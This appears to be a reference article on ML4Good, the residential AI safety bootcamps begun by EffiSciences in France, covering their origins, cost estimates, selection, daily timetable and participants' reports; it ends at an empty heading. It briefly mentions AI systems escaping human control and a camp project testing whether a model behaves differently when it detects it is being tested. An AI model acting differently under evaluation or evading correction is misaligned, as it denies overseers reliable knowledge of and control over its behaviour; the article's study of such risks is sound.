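# ML4Good: residential AI safety bootcamps and their spread from France

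## What is ML4Good, and whom is it for?

ML4Good is an organisation that runs free residential training camps for people who want to work on AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Each camp has about 20 participants and lasts a little over a week. The name is short for "Machine Learning for Good". The French non-profit EffiSciences started the camps in 2022, when they mainly taught machine learning, the technique of training computer systems on data instead of writing every rule by hand. ML4Good now also teaches policy and strategy, and has held camps well beyond France.

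ML4Good's camps now last eight days and are taught in English, according to its call for the summer 2026 season (ML4Good, 2026). The organisation pays for tuition, accommodation and meals. Participants buy their own travel, though those who need help can get some support for journeys within the region. Applicants choose one of two tracks. The technical track is for people with some technical background who want jobs that require technical knowledge of AI safety. The "Governance & Strategy" track is for people who would contribute through policy, governance, strategy, operations, media work or field-building. The call offered two camps in each track, with three of the four in France and one in the UK.

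Earlier camps were slightly longer. The first ones took ten days, and so did the two European camps that ML4Good advertised in March 2025.

### AI safety and field-building

ML4Good uses "AI safety" to mean work on "catastrophic and existential AI risk", although the term could also cover problems with faulty chatbots or driverless cars. A catastrophe in this sense harms people on a very large scale, and an existential one would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Some of the concern is about misuse, for example by a group that uses AI to build a weapon or break into computer networks. Much of the rest is about loss of control, in which an AI system might pursue aims its developers never intended when people could no longer correct it or switch it off. In *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (2023), Dana, Ségerie and Berthet described AI safety as overlapping with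 the neighbouring field of AI ethics, observed that AI ethics was better established in French universities, and hoped that researchers from both fields would work together.

For years these worries circulated mainly among specialists. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), a report on a picnic for people in the AI safety scene, attributed their arrival in the national conversation to recent events, including the OpenAI hack of the AI platform Hugging Face and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher. The guests shared a sense of urgency but disagreed about the remedy. One, who researches AI agents at a software company, accepted that safety is an engineering problem but favoured international cooperation to slow the race. A protest organiser wanted all advanced AI development to stop, and a third guest wanted heavy regulation and legal liability for AI companies.

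ML4Good's two tracks follow a similar split between technical research and governance. Technical researchers examine a model's internal workings to find out how it reaches its answers (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities, and look for training methods that make a model behave as intended. People in AI governance work on the rules around AI systems, such as laws, company policies and agreements between states.

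Field-building is the work of bringing people into a field and helping them stay. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour is AI safety research, while organising a course that teaches people to run such tests is field-building. *Field Building Projects*, a list from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, includes workshops, competitions, fellowships and online resources intended to lower barriers to entry and expand the research community. Field-building has also become a career, and ML4Good names it among the jobs its governance track prepares people for.

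All of ML4Good's activity falls under this heading. An eight-day camp produces no significant safety research, so its value depends on what participants do in the following years and on whether they would have done it without the camp.

### Between a reading course and a first position

A newcomer can learn the basic arguments about AI risk from home. BlueDot Impact, for instance, runs beginner-friendly courses that help people enter the field, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* (2026). Finding paid work on the problem is harder. Research fellowships take people who can begin a project under a mentor, and employers want people who can already do the job. Applicants also compete with people who could earn far more elsewhere. One person Marketplace interviewed turned down a software job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 for an AI safety fellowship at a third of the pay.

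ML4Good recruits people between those stages. They have read about AI risk or finished a course, and they take the danger seriously, but they have no project to show and few contacts. *Reflections on ML4Good*, an account by a participant in the 2024 German camp, describes this position well. The participant had a latent interest in AI safety and needed to widen their network, build technical skills and find out what opportunities existed.

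After EffiSciences had spent a year running courses, talks, hackathons and camps in France, Dana and colleagues called the existing routes into AI safety research "clogged". Many of the students they had trained never took the final step into research because they could not find a first internship or programme. Independent study did not solve this problem. In November 2022, EffiSciences had set up four groups of five students, most of them former camp participants, to work on AI safety projects largely unsupervised. The remote groups soon stopped meeting, and some members gave up because they lacked time and motivation.

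The same organisers concluded that the camps did at least as much good by getting people started as by teaching them. Participants left believing they could be doing meaningful work within two years, which many had not thought possible. This was the organisers' own reading of their first year, and they had no comparison group. Their conclusion does explain the camps' design. If the main obstacle is that capable people do not see themselves as candidates, a short, intense stay among others with the same intention may remove it.

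A camp can give participants skills, contacts and the confidence to apply, but it can do little about the shortage of places. Where internships are scarce, a better-prepared applicant may just take one that would have gone to someone else. Aware of this limit, Dana and colleagues advised other field-builders to expect most of their impact from a very small number of exceptionally able or motivated people, and planned to open their own internships.

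### How the camp compares with other programmes

Several other programmes train people for the same field, and ML4Good took material from three of them. AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) is a part-time online course on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. EA Cambridge's *AGI Safety Fundamentals Curriculum and Application* describes the course as intended to be accessible without any knowledge of machine learning, though expected to be most useful to people with technical backgrounds. In MLAB, a three-week bootcamp, the California AI safety research organisation Redwood Research taught machine-learning engineering to people who could already program. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, trains engineers for technical safety work over four to five weeks. For its ninth round, in London from 5 October to 6 November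 2026, ARENA expected to accept around 30 people who code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and it gave applicants a coding test. MATS comes later in a career than the others, since its fellows do research instead of preparing for it. In autumn 2026 it offered them $5,000 a month for ten weeks of work under mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research.

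| Programme | Length and form | Entry level | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGISF | Part-time, online | No machine learning needed | Introduce the field and its arguments |
| ML4Good | 8 days, residential | A first step into AI safety; some technical background for the technical track | Start people on a career in the field |
| MLAB | 3 weeks, full-time | Able to program | Teach machine-learning engineering |
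| ARENA | 4–5 weeks, full-time | Good Python, some university mathematics | Train engineers for technical safety work |
| MATS | 10 weeks, full-time, with a stipend | Ready for mentored research | Produce research and researchers |

EffiSciences built the original camp by condensing parts of MLAB and AGISF into ten days. Dana and colleagues chose the shorter length because they thought most of the benefit came from launching people into the field, not from "teaching them a ton of things about technical ML". They also reported that their camp cost far less per person than MLAB. But it covers technical subjects in less depth than ARENA, which spends a full week on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and further weeks on reinforcement learning and model evaluations. ML4Good participants cover subjects of this kind within a few days. In 2025, ML4Good's staff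 described ARENA as extremely technical and their own camps as more concerned with AI safety in general.

Someone who has read the AGISF material might attend ML4Good, go on to ARENA for engineering practice and then apply to MATS. ML4Good and ARENA each have MATS fellows among their alumni. Nobody has to take every step, and a software engineer with ten years' experience may need little beyond the week of orientation, which is one reason ML4Good has become more interested in such people.

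### The intended participant

The camps began as a student programme. In *Application to become an AI Safety Project Mentor*, an early form for recruiting supervisors, EffiSciences referred to "bootcamps for French university students" and promised mentors students from the country's best engineering schools and universities. An ML4Good staff member later said that participants had mainly been master's and PhD students, but had joined after that period and admitted to some guesswork. By mid-2023 EffiSciences was aiming its next camps at international candidates, and Dana and colleagues were impressed by the level of the applicants.

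ML4Good sought "motivated individuals with some coding experience" for its 2024 UK and German camps, and set the same expectation in its March 2025 call. Participants could still come from different fields. In *ML4Good*, former participant stonehenge0 remembered mostly computer scientists, with some physicists, policy makers and behavioural scientists.

By 2025 the organisers were also deliberately recruiting people with work experience, and they gave two reasons. The first was that their "AI timelines", or estimates of how soon very capable AI will arrive, had shortened, and the board wanted participants who could contribute right away, without first doing several fellowships. If those estimates are right, a student who still needs a degree, an internship and two fellowships may start work too late to make a difference. The second was that organisations in the field have many kinds of post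 to fill, and a group made up only of academics suits few of the non-academic ones.

The organisers gave no figures comparing students and professionals to support their point about placement. The point does fit what EffiSciences found in 2023, when its students could not get first internships, since people with a professional record have less need of one. The argument from timelines depends on the forecasts behind it. If advanced AI arrives decades later than the organisers expect, the students they now favour less would have had time to become senior researchers.

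The calls of 2025 and 2026 reflect the change. In *ML4G Is Launching Its First Ever Governance Bootcamp*, ML4Good invited people from diverse backgrounds to a camp in July 2025 and required no technical knowledge. For the spring 2026 season, it addressed people who wanted to start a career in AI safety or move into it from another field, and was "especially excited" about "early- to late-career professionals" who could contribute in the near term. In 2023, EffiSciences had spoken of meaningful work within two years, so the organisers now want contributions sooner, just as they now expect advanced AI sooner.

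Students can still apply. In the summer 2026 call, ML4Good counted early-career researchers among its best applicants, next to engineers, policy professionals and "ambitious generalists". It asked for three things besides residence in or near the region:

- motivation to make a difference in AI safety
- a first step already taken, such as a BlueDot or university course, events with a local university group, or extensive reading
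- a next step in view, whether a fellowship, a job or an ambitious project

The technical requirements have therefore stayed modest, while the organisers expect more familiarity with AI safety and a clearer plan. Staff said in 2025 that they weigh an applicant's motives and intentions more heavily than technical background.

Practical conditions also limit who can attend. ML4Good reserves its camps for people who live in or near the host region, and said in its summer 2026 application form that this was to reduce travel and build regional communities. In the spring call, it also asked for 10 to 20 hours of preparation before arrival. Returning applicants had to confirm in the *Autumn '26 Re-application* that they would do this preparation and that they could not do anything else during the camp. This is difficult for someone with a job or children, but less so than ARENA's five weeks or the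 ten weeks of MATS, for which most employees would have to resign or negotiate a long leave.

ML4Good has had trouble finding the professionals it wants to recruit. It posts its calls for applicants on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where AI risk is a familiar topic. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.) In 2025 staff said that reaching motivated people outside this circle was one of their main difficulties, and that they had not yet worked out what message would attract them.

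ML4Good may soon widen its range of intended participants again. In its form for teachers who want to work in the first quarter of 2027, it mentions a bootcamp for founders, for which it seeks people with experience in both AI safety and starting organisations. It also lists biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous disease outbreaks, among teachers' possible areas of expertise.

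## How did ML4Good grow out of student organising in France?

EffiSciences started in January 2022 as a student group that wanted French researchers to work on what its members saw as the century's most pressing problems. It chose AI safety, biological risks and climate change. One founder, Jérémy Andréoletti, was a PhD student in evolutionary biology at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, where he had also helped start an effective altruism group. He admitted in his Effective Altruism Forum profile that growing a new organisation in one's free time was difficult. Another co-founder, Siméon Campos, later founded SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk, according to his OECD biography.

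The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $9,600 for EffiSciences' work with students and described the recipient as "a university student group based in France". By June 2023 the group had four employees and about 20 volunteers.

### The AI safety unit

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (also spelled Ségerie) headed the AI safety unit from 2022 to 2024, according to his CV (Segerie, 2026). He was no longer a student, having finished the MVA, a master's programme in mathematics, vision and machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay, in 2021 and then joined a start-up as chief technology officer. According to a 2024 funding request on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, Florent Berthet, who became EffiSciences' executive director, had earlier co-founded and run EA France. The same request listed Manuel Bimich as involved with the AI unit from its early days.

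Segerie says he founded ML4Good, designed its curriculum and led the first French camps in person. His colleagues' Manifund request also credited him with starting the camps, and Carolina Oliveira, then on ML4Good's staff, called him the original creator of the curriculum in a 2025 interview with Gergő Gaspar.

The unit concentrated on a few very selective institutions around Paris. It taught at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, including the latter's MVA master's programme, from which Segerie had graduated. Dana and colleagues described these as three top universities, counting the MVA separately. They expected many MVA students to become leading AI researchers. They argued that France and other European countries had a lot of neglected potential because most of their most talented students had not yet heard about the most serious risks from AI.

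### A year of trying formats

The EffiSciences unit began without a settled plan to run camps. In its first year or so, it tried seven kinds of activity and reached about 700 students. Dana and colleagues published the results on 30 June 2023, with a frank assessment of each activity.

| Format | Attendance | What the organisers reported afterwards | Cost they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good camps | 36 people at 2 camps | 16 highly involved in the field | About €900 per participant |
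| Turing Seminar | 40 students on 3 courses | 5 looking to build their skills, 2 due to teach the course | Not given |
| One-day trainings | 45 students on 3 days | A good filter for the camps | €100 for food |
| EffiSciences' own hackathons | About 150 students at 2 events | 3 highly involved | About €12,000 |
| Apart Research hackathons | 4 events, mostly for people already in the group | 3 prizes, nothing published yet | Very little |
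| Talks | 250 students | About 10 still in contact | Not given |
| Lovelace study groups | 20 students in 4 groups | Did not work well | Not given |

The Turing Seminar was a for-credit university course that EffiSciences adapted from the AGISF reading course. It had ten two-hour sessions, and Segerie, the main teacher, prepared about a thousand slides for it. He began with what the best AI systems could do, moved on to the ways they might cause serious harm, and finished with interpretability. The teachers found that even an academic course needed exercises and ten-minute discussions to keep students involved.

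The seminar drew fewer people into the field than its organisers had hoped, because many of the strongest students wanted internships in France and could not find any related to AI safety. Dana and colleagues still considered the course worth running because it strengthened the group's credibility and its relationship with the universities. Segerie describes it on his CV as the first accredited university course on the safety of general-purpose AI in the EU. In 2024 CeSIA, the Paris centre he now directs, made a similar claim about continental Europe, but put a question mark after it.

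For the training days, the unit compressed the seminar into one day of talks and exercises, leaving out some technical detail. The organisers had to prepare the talks and workshops, but their only expense was food. They liked the format and planned to repeat it regularly. It also helped them find suitable people for the camps.

EffiSciences' organisers were much less pleased with their own hackathons, though these drew large numbers. They held the first in October 2022 with the group 42 AI and invited the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Stuart Armstrong to speak. The second began in January 2023, ran remotely for two months, and was part of the coursework for an AI class. Both dealt with robustness to distribution shift, meaning whether a model still works on data unlike its training data.

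The task description for the second event, EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), illustrates the problem with a medical example. Developers train a model to recognise a collapsed lung from images of hospital patients. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, which appears as an easily visible straight line. The model can score well by detecting the drain instead of the collapsed lung, but it will then fail on patients who haven't been treated yet. The training images fit both rules, so they don't show which one the developers intended. EffiSciences considered this a sub-problem of alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people intend, because a system could learn the wrong goal in the same way. Under the rules in EffiSciences' *New Hackathon*, entrants could not label images by hand or bring in other datasets, and had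 to find a method that coped with the ambiguity.

Dana and colleagues judged that they had spent too much time and money on these two events for what they achieved. Students had spent their time on PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, when they could have been thinking about the risks of the technology. The organisers wrote that they would hold a "thinkathon" instead if they did it again. They did see one lasting benefit in the hackathons, which introduced a good number of people and institutions in France to EffiSciences.

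EffiSciences thought far better of the hackathons it hosted for Apart Research, an organisation that runs short AI safety research competitions. EffiSciences only had to book a university room, and Apart paid for the food. The four events covered interpretability (twice), verification and governance. Teams from EffiSciences came first and fourth in an interpretability round and second in the governance round, though none had turned its entry into a published paper by June 2023. The hackathons suited students who already knew the arguments and had some technical skill, since they could start doing research within two days, but were much less useful for finding new people.

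Talks had the opposite purpose and mostly failed. The speakers adapted Shah's introductory material for students who knew little machine learning, and the group also hosted a Q&A with Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher. Dana and colleagues blamed the poor results on the lack of quick feedback and concluded that people need one-to-one contact before they become engaged. Separate talks for academics, with speakers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, led to some collaborations, though.

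Members of the Lovelace groups soon stopped meeting or gave up. EffiSciences had hoped that they would hold each other to account and need less mentoring. They could ask for help when they got stuck, but did not. The organisers later recommended that anyone repeating the experiment set a minimum amount of weekly work, encourage weekly meetings and provide mentoring at least every three weeks. They replaced the groups with a simpler Friday meeting at ENS Ulm, which consisted of a talk, a discussion and an afternoon or so of working side by side. Within two months, attendance grew from a couple of people to about 15.

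Personal contact comes up repeatedly in these verdicts. The talks lacked it, the study groups lost it when they went online, and the Friday meetings restored it. A camp provides plenty of it because the teachers and students live in the same house. This experience gave the organisers a plausible reason to prefer the camp even before they counted its results.

### Turning three weeks into ten days

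Most members of the Lovelace groups had already attended a camp by November 2022, so the first one took place before then. In its call for the summer 2023 camp, EffiSciences credited MLAB for the technical programme. The connection probably came through Segerie, who also worked as a teaching assistant at MLAB in Berkeley.

An undated French flyer, EffiSciences' *ML for Good*, shows how informal the early camps were. It advertised a free camp, at least the second, in a rented house that would probably be near Paris "comme la dernière fois" (like last time). The organisers planned to set the dates around applicants' availability. They asked for strong motivation, a little coding experience, a year of higher education that included mathematics, and a wish to improve the world. They told anyone unsure about the coding to apply anyway, and said they would find a solution if it was a problem.

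The organisers made the camp much shorter than MLAB because they mainly wanted to get people started in the field, and because they preferred to continue the technical training afterwards, through study groups and hackathons. The lower cost also made the camp easier for a small group of volunteers to repeat.

The plan for later training was the weak point. The Lovelace groups, the obvious follow-up for people who had just left a camp, collapsed. Apart's hackathons worked better, but each lasted only a couple of days. Participants who wanted the other half of an MLAB-style education had to find it elsewhere, and some later went to longer programmes such as ARENA.

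EffiSciences' advertising for the camp also did not fully match its reasons for valuing it. In the flyer and the summer 2023 call, the organisers promised an "extremely solid" grounding in deep learning, enough for participants to carry out research projects of their choice. Dana and colleagues, writing for fellow organisers at about the same time, put more weight on motivation and first steps. Both accounts could be true of a strong student with a good mathematical background, but the advertisement was optimistic for someone with a year of university mathematics and little coding.

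Nobody tested whether ten days did as much good as three weeks would have. The unit's first-year activities did not include a longer camp, and MLAB selected people who could already program, so comparing the two groups of alumni would provide little evidence about the effect of length. The organisers based their decision on their impression of how participants had changed and on what they could afford.

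### ExTRA and the shortage of internships

By June 2023 the unit had set out its approach as a theory of change, an account of how its activities should lead to the result it wanted. The organisers called it ExTRA, for "Exposure, Technical upskilling, Research and Alignment". A student first hears about the risks and takes them seriously, then learns enough machine learning to be useful and starts doing research. Enough good research, together with concrete measures in AI governance, should eventually help to make advanced AI safe.

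EffiSciences had worked mainly on the first two steps. Its talks, training days and seminar mostly provided exposure, while the camps combined exposure with technical training. It wanted a more direct role in research and planned to leave the last steps, especially promoting governance measures, to other organisations.

The unit also wanted to make AI safety respectable in French universities. Entering the field is less risky for students who can write a thesis on it, because they do not have to choose between AI safety and an academic career. This is why the organisers kept the Turing Seminar despite its modest results and considered opening a research laboratory in Paris.

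ExTRA got stuck at its third step. Volunteers can expose and train more students by holding more events, but a research placement requires a supervisor's time and usually a salary, and the field had few internships and PhD positions. Dana and colleagues wrote that they could no longer rely only on programmes such as SERI MATS, as MATS was then called. Yet EffiSciences had told applicants, in the flyer and the summer 2023 call, that meetings with experts at the camp would offer opportunities to find internships.

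One response was to recruit mentors. On its volunteer form, EffiSciences asked them to supervise one to three students on a technical or conceptual project for an hour or two a week over about three months. This gave students a project to show and someone experienced to talk to, which the Lovelace groups had lacked. Supervision was still limited, and a camp of 20 would need seven mentors even if each took three students.

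EffiSciences planned to open its own internships. By June 2023 it had taken on one research intern, and it hoped to add grants if it could raise the money. When it set up CeSIA in the spring of 2024, it sought funding on Manifund with a proposed first-year budget that included $50,000 for research grants and internships and $212,000 for staff salaries. On the Manifund page, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda questioned whether such a small organisation should attempt advocacy, research and field-building at once. Berthet agreed that it might have to narrow its work later, but he wanted to keep the field-building because after two years the team knew how much time it took and relied on it to find volunteers.

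The camps could grow much faster than the internships. A group in another country could reuse the programme, the notebooks and even the teachers, and groups in Switzerland and Germany were already doing so in 2023. EffiSciences had no comparable way to add research supervisors.

### Was the camp the most cost-effective format?

In the 2025 interview, Oliveira described ML4Good's origin as an experiment. She said the founder had tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp, and had found the bootcamp "the most cost-effective way" of persuading participants to work on AI safety full-time. She added that she had not been there at the very beginning. Dana and colleagues, who had, called the camp their best and most successful programme but did not compare the formats' cost-effectiveness. They also listed no online course among the year's main activities, although the second hackathon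 was remote and recordings of a training day went on YouTube.

Their main measure was the "counterfactual full-time equivalent", an estimate of how much extra AI safety work people would do in the coming months because of EffiSciences, expressed as a number of full-time workers. Two people who each work half-time because of a camp count as one. By this measure the two French camps, which had 36 participants, produced 7.4 full-time equivalents, or 3.7 per camp. That was about a third of the 23 produced by all the unit's activities, which were spread over 43 people. The total also included work by the unit's own founders and volunteers, on the reasoning that they would not have done all of it without the unit.

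These figures make the camp look productive, but they rest on a broad definition of "full-time work". Dana and colleagues counted people who were studying, writing blog posts or helping to run courses, as well as those with internships or policy work, so a full-time equivalent was not necessarily a job. The organisers also made their own estimates of what would have happened without the camp.

At €900 each, the 36 camp participants cost about €32,400, or roughly €2,000 for each of the 16 who became highly involved. The hackathons cost about €12,000 and produced three such people, or about €4,000 each. By this rough estimate, the camp was about twice as cost-effective as the hackathons, which supports that part of Oliveira's claim.

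The size of the camps' advantage over the hackathons depends on what the €900 covered. Dana and colleagues did not itemise it, and EffiSciences relied heavily on volunteers. By 2025 an average camp cost €30,000, and Oliveira named staff as the largest expense. Two camps at that price, with the same 16 people highly involved afterwards, would come to €3,750 per person, which is hardly better than the hackathons. Oliveira believed that the early camps had probably cost more than the later ones because the organisers had not yet worked out their routines. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 figure unless Oliveira and Dana's team counted different things.

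The camp has not been shown to have an advantage over the cheaper formats. A training day cost €100 in food, so if 20 training days had led to just one highly involved person, they would have matched the camp's cash cost per highly involved person. Preparation time could change this result considerably, as it could for the seminar, but Dana and colleagues did not estimate the cost of the organisers' hours for either format.

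The formats also attracted different people. Camp applicants had to be very motivated and give up more than a week, whereas some hackathon entrants were completing an assignment. One would therefore expect a higher proportion of committed people after the camp even if neither event had changed anyone's mind. Many students also attended more than one activity. Someone might hear about AI risk at a training day, attend a camp and begin research at an Apart hackathon, and the organisers then had to decide how much of that person's later work to credit to each. If the training days filtered people as well as the organisers thought, some of the camp's success was due to those days, which cost almost nothing.

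## How does a camp run, from application to last day?

Applicants to ML4Good camps start with a written form. In early 2025, ML4Good expected the form to take 30 to 60 minutes and limited each answer to 750 characters. Its questions covered areas including communication skills, technical skills and experience with AI safety. Applicants did not have to be strong in all of these, since the organisers wanted a group with different strengths. By 2026, the form took 30 to 45 minutes, and applicants could answer in bullet points and read all the questions in advance.

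### Selection

A regional camp typically receives 130 to 150 applications, according to figures that ML4Good's staff gave in 2025. The staff interview about 40 applicants and accept about 20 of them, so about one in seven applicants gets a place. The staff said that these typical numbers vary by region.

Some people who are accepted do not attend. Only 26 people came to one camp planned for 30. Those who passed selection for an earlier camp but could not attend can use a short re-application form. If many of them return in the same season, new applicants compete for fewer than 20 places.

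ML4Good used to select applicants on the written form alone. It recently added an interview because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made written applications harder to judge. An applicant with little interest in AI safety can now get a convincing statement of motivation from a chatbot. The interview lasts about 15 minutes, with three or four questions on why the applicant wants to do this work and what they intend to do next. The staff said that people review every application and that they use no AI in selection.

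ML4Good has also become stricter about the use of AI in applications. For the spring 2026 camps, it asked applicants to avoid LLM outputs. In the summer form, it repeated the request and warned that it would reject applications written by AI. It did not explain how it would recognise them, and a reviewer could mistake a careful but stiff writer for a chatbot. The interview is probably a fairer check because the applicant has to answer in person. But it lasts only fifteen minutes, and a fluent speaker may seem more committed than an equally serious applicant who is less comfortable in English.

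Staff give motivation and plans priority over technical background, which makes sense because people can learn only a little in a week. A weaker programmer with a firm plan can keep studying for months afterwards, while an excellent one who doesn't intend to change career may do nothing further. The organisers also offer little support after the camp, so they need people who will continue on their own. But these people are also the most likely to have entered the field without a camp, which makes the camp's effect harder to measure.

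### Preparation and travel

Once accepted, participants receive a guide to the camp and join a group on Slack, a messaging service, where they can get to know each other. The organisers ask about practical matters such as allergies, travel, and whether someone gets up early or stays up late. By then, participants have promised to spend 10 to 20 hours preparing. In a 2024 application form, ML4Good warned that it could give away the place of anyone who did not do this work.

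A participant in the UK camp of March 2024 found the preparation tasks too wide-ranging, and too much for most of the group. The organisers agreed that they should improve this. Six months later, a software engineer who attended the next UK camp still wanted someone to check on participants' progress beforehand, and would have swapped some of the theory for practice with programming tools (*ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp Experience Report*).

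Participants in the September 2025 Singapore camp had to read the first three chapters of the *AI Safety Atlas*, a textbook by CeSIA. According to *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*, the course seemed to follow those chapters.

ML4Good requires participants to live in or near the host region, but the details of this rule have varied. According to its 2024 form, ML4Good accepted people living in EU countries or Norway, while for its summer 2026 camps in France and the UK it welcomed applicants from all over Europe (ML4Good, 2026). In 2025 it capped travel support at €180 per person, which would pay for many trips within Europe but cover less of the cost in a region where participants live thousands of kilometres apart.

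### The house and the staff

EffiSciences held its summer 2023 camp in a large rented house. The German camp of 2024 also took place in a large house, which *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* describes as "a giant house in the middle of nowhere", with 25 participants, five teaching assistants, three organisers and a cook. The two UK camps of 2024 took place in Blackpool at CEEALAR, a residence known as the EA Hotel. It had a small gym, musical instruments, games and workspaces, though the software engineer who stayed there in September would have preferred a different town.

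Every camp has at least one teacher and usually two to four assistants, which in a group of 20 means one member of the teaching team for every four to seven participants. In 2025 ML4Good's staff thought two experienced assistants could be enough for a group of that size, but two new ones would struggle. The organisation had two full-time employees at the time and hired everyone else on contract.

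Assistants teach some sessions, help participants in others, lead discussion groups and can suggest changes to the curriculum. They also talk to participants and make them feel welcome. When ML4Good advertised the role in 2024, it expected about 15 hours of preparation and then about nine hours of work a day, with some time off. A separate organiser finds the venue, advertises the camp locally and attends it. ML4Good estimated this work at 150 hours over four months.

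New teachers learn largely by doing the work. ML4Good takes assistants with varying levels of experience, and in 2024 it encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure of the material or their teaching. Someone who might later lead a camp can first co-teach one with an established teacher. ML4Good's staff described this as a way to keep the camps going as they spread to more regions. Each camp needs enough experienced teachers to help the beginners while also looking after 20 participants.

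Teachers can also apply directly, at any time of year. For its 2027 camps, ML4Good asks them for examples of teaching material and short written answers on the main risks from AI and how best to deal with them. It sends some technical teachers to governance camps and vice versa. Participants in the March 2024 UK camp benefited from a similar mix, because each teacher had a speciality and would discuss it with them individually.

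### A day at the camp

Two participants in the UK camps of 2024 published a typical timetable, one from March and the other from September.

| Part of the day | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Early morning | Lecture from 9:00 | Two lectures from 9:00, usually one technical and one conceptual |
| Late morning | Coding exercises, then a workshop with discussion | Coding exercises |
| Afternoon | Small-group project, such as a literature review, until 18:30 | Lecture, then a workshop or independent reading |
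| Evening | Dinner, then presentations until 21:00 | Discussion, questions, events and feedback until 19:30, then dinner |
| Working time without breaks | Nearly 10 hours | About 8½ hours |

Participants do the coding exercises alone, in pairs or in small teams, using Jupyter notebooks, which combine explanations with code they can edit and run. In September, those who understood a topic explained it to others who lacked the background, which matters in a group that can include both undergraduates and postdoctoral researchers. People who already know a topic can use the time differently. In March, one master's student who had already studied much of the technical material wrote critiques of research papers instead, as the teachers had suggested.

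Discussions and workshops take up much of the rest of the day. In March, the teachers mostly stayed in the background and avoided imposing their own opinions. Guest speakers also visit or call in. In Singapore they included Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, who spoke on governance, and Mike Zijdel of Catalyze, who spoke on starting organisations.

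The Singapore camp ran from 9:00 to 19:30, the same hours as the September camp. Its 14 participants spent most of the first day on practical exercises and had more lectures and discussions on some later days. At the UK camp in September 2024, every session was voluntary, but nearly everyone went to all of them.

### Career sessions and final projects

The organisers want participants to leave with something definite to do next, so they set aside time for career planning. In Singapore, participants discussed their plans with an assigned partner and gave each other feedback. The instructors then ran separate planning sessions. At the March 2024 UK camp, participants drew partners at random on arrival, and each pair agreed to hold each other to their intentions.

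Teachers also introduced habits meant to help with such plans. With "Hamming questions", named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, people ask themselves what the most important problems in their field are and why they are not working on them. In "Murphyjitsu", they imagine that a plan has already failed, work out the most likely reason and fix it in advance. A teacher also mentioned a vacancy at BlueDot Impact, and one participant in March applied for it.

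A camp ends with a project that participants choose themselves. In Singapore they had about ten hours for it over roughly two days. Some investigated technical or policy questions, including whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Many worked together on a system for holding each other to their plans for fellowships or field-building. *Experience Report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* describes one participant spending the last day and a half of the May 2026 camp on fellowship applications and on starting to write about the camp.

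Many of these projects are therefore not research, and ten hours is too little time to do much research. Participants who need a project to show an employer will have to keep working on it at home. Those who don't may gain more from finishing an application they had been putting off.

### From ten days to eight

ML4Good still advertised ten days for its European camps of May and June 2025, and for its first governance camp that July. The Singapore camp, held from 20 to 28 September 2025, lasted eight days, as did all the camps ML4Good announced for 2026. Earlier in 2025, staff had already mentioned eight-day camps. Participants sometimes count differently because ML4Good's dates include the days of arrival and departure. This is probably why stonehenge0 remembered eleven days, and why the participant in Lyon counted seven days of content.

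ML4Good stated the new length in its 2026 calls but gave no reason for it. A shorter camp costs less to staff and house, and it should suit the professionals ML4Good now wants to recruit. The dates only partly support the second explanation. Including travel days, each of the three ten-day camps in Europe in 2025 took up seven weekdays. Of the ten camps in the spring and summer calls of 2026, six still took up seven weekdays, two took up six, and two, which ran from a Saturday to the Sunday of the following week, took up five. For most of those camps, an employee needed as much leave as before but kept one more weekend free.

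The organisers seem to have protected the project when they shortened the camp. Later participants in Singapore and Lyon had up to a day less for it than the two and a half days ML4Good had planned in spring 2025, but a day and a half was also usual at the ten-day UK camps of 2024. Most of the time cut must have come from lectures, exercises and reading. If ML4Good is right that the camp mainly helps people get started, this was a sensible place to cut, though participants who came for technical training lose the most.

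### What living together is supposed to add

EffiSciences wanted participants to share a house partly because it hoped they would become friends and work together later. In Germany, participants plunged into an ice-cold lake, and two of them teamed up for a game against a strong chess player. In Lyon, a documentary about AI led to a discussion that lasted past midnight. At the March 2024 camp in Blackpool, each person had an envelope in which others could leave anonymous compliments.

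The stay can also change what people consider normal. One participant in that camp had no friends or colleagues who knew about AI safety, and had felt that working on it was strange. After ten days among people who all took it seriously, they no longer felt that way. The participant in Singapore had not been confident about entering the field, and thought an unwelcoming group would have made them less inclined to enter it.

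Such a change of attitude could come from social pressure as well as from good arguments, and a closed group in a remote house is a good setting for both. Two participants considered the danger of social pressure and were reassured. The master's student in Blackpool thought the range of backgrounds made it easier to disagree, since many people had no connection with effective altruism. The participant in Lyon had expected a uniform message that AI is dangerous and governments must regulate it, but found people arguing about timelines, policies and whether the field depended too much on one philosophical tradition.

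Some evidence goes beyond these impressions, though none of it isolates the effect of the shared house. EffiSciences' Friday meetings succeeded after the remote study groups had failed, which suggests that personal contact helps people persist. But those meetings were not residential, so they equally suggest that people can get some of the benefit without living together. ML4Good reported in a job description from early 2025, *Governance Curriculum Developer and Lead Instructor*, that its camp in Brazil had led people to create or revive four local AI safety groups. Outsiders could check this result, but any event that brought the same people together might have produced it.

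In the same job description, the organisers reported that participants consistently gave the camp more than 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, but did not state how many people had answered. Such scores are good evidence that participants enjoyed the camp and valued the teaching, but not that they changed jobs afterwards. ML4Good has not published a direct test comparing a residential camp with the same course taught to people who live at home.

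### Participants' criticisms

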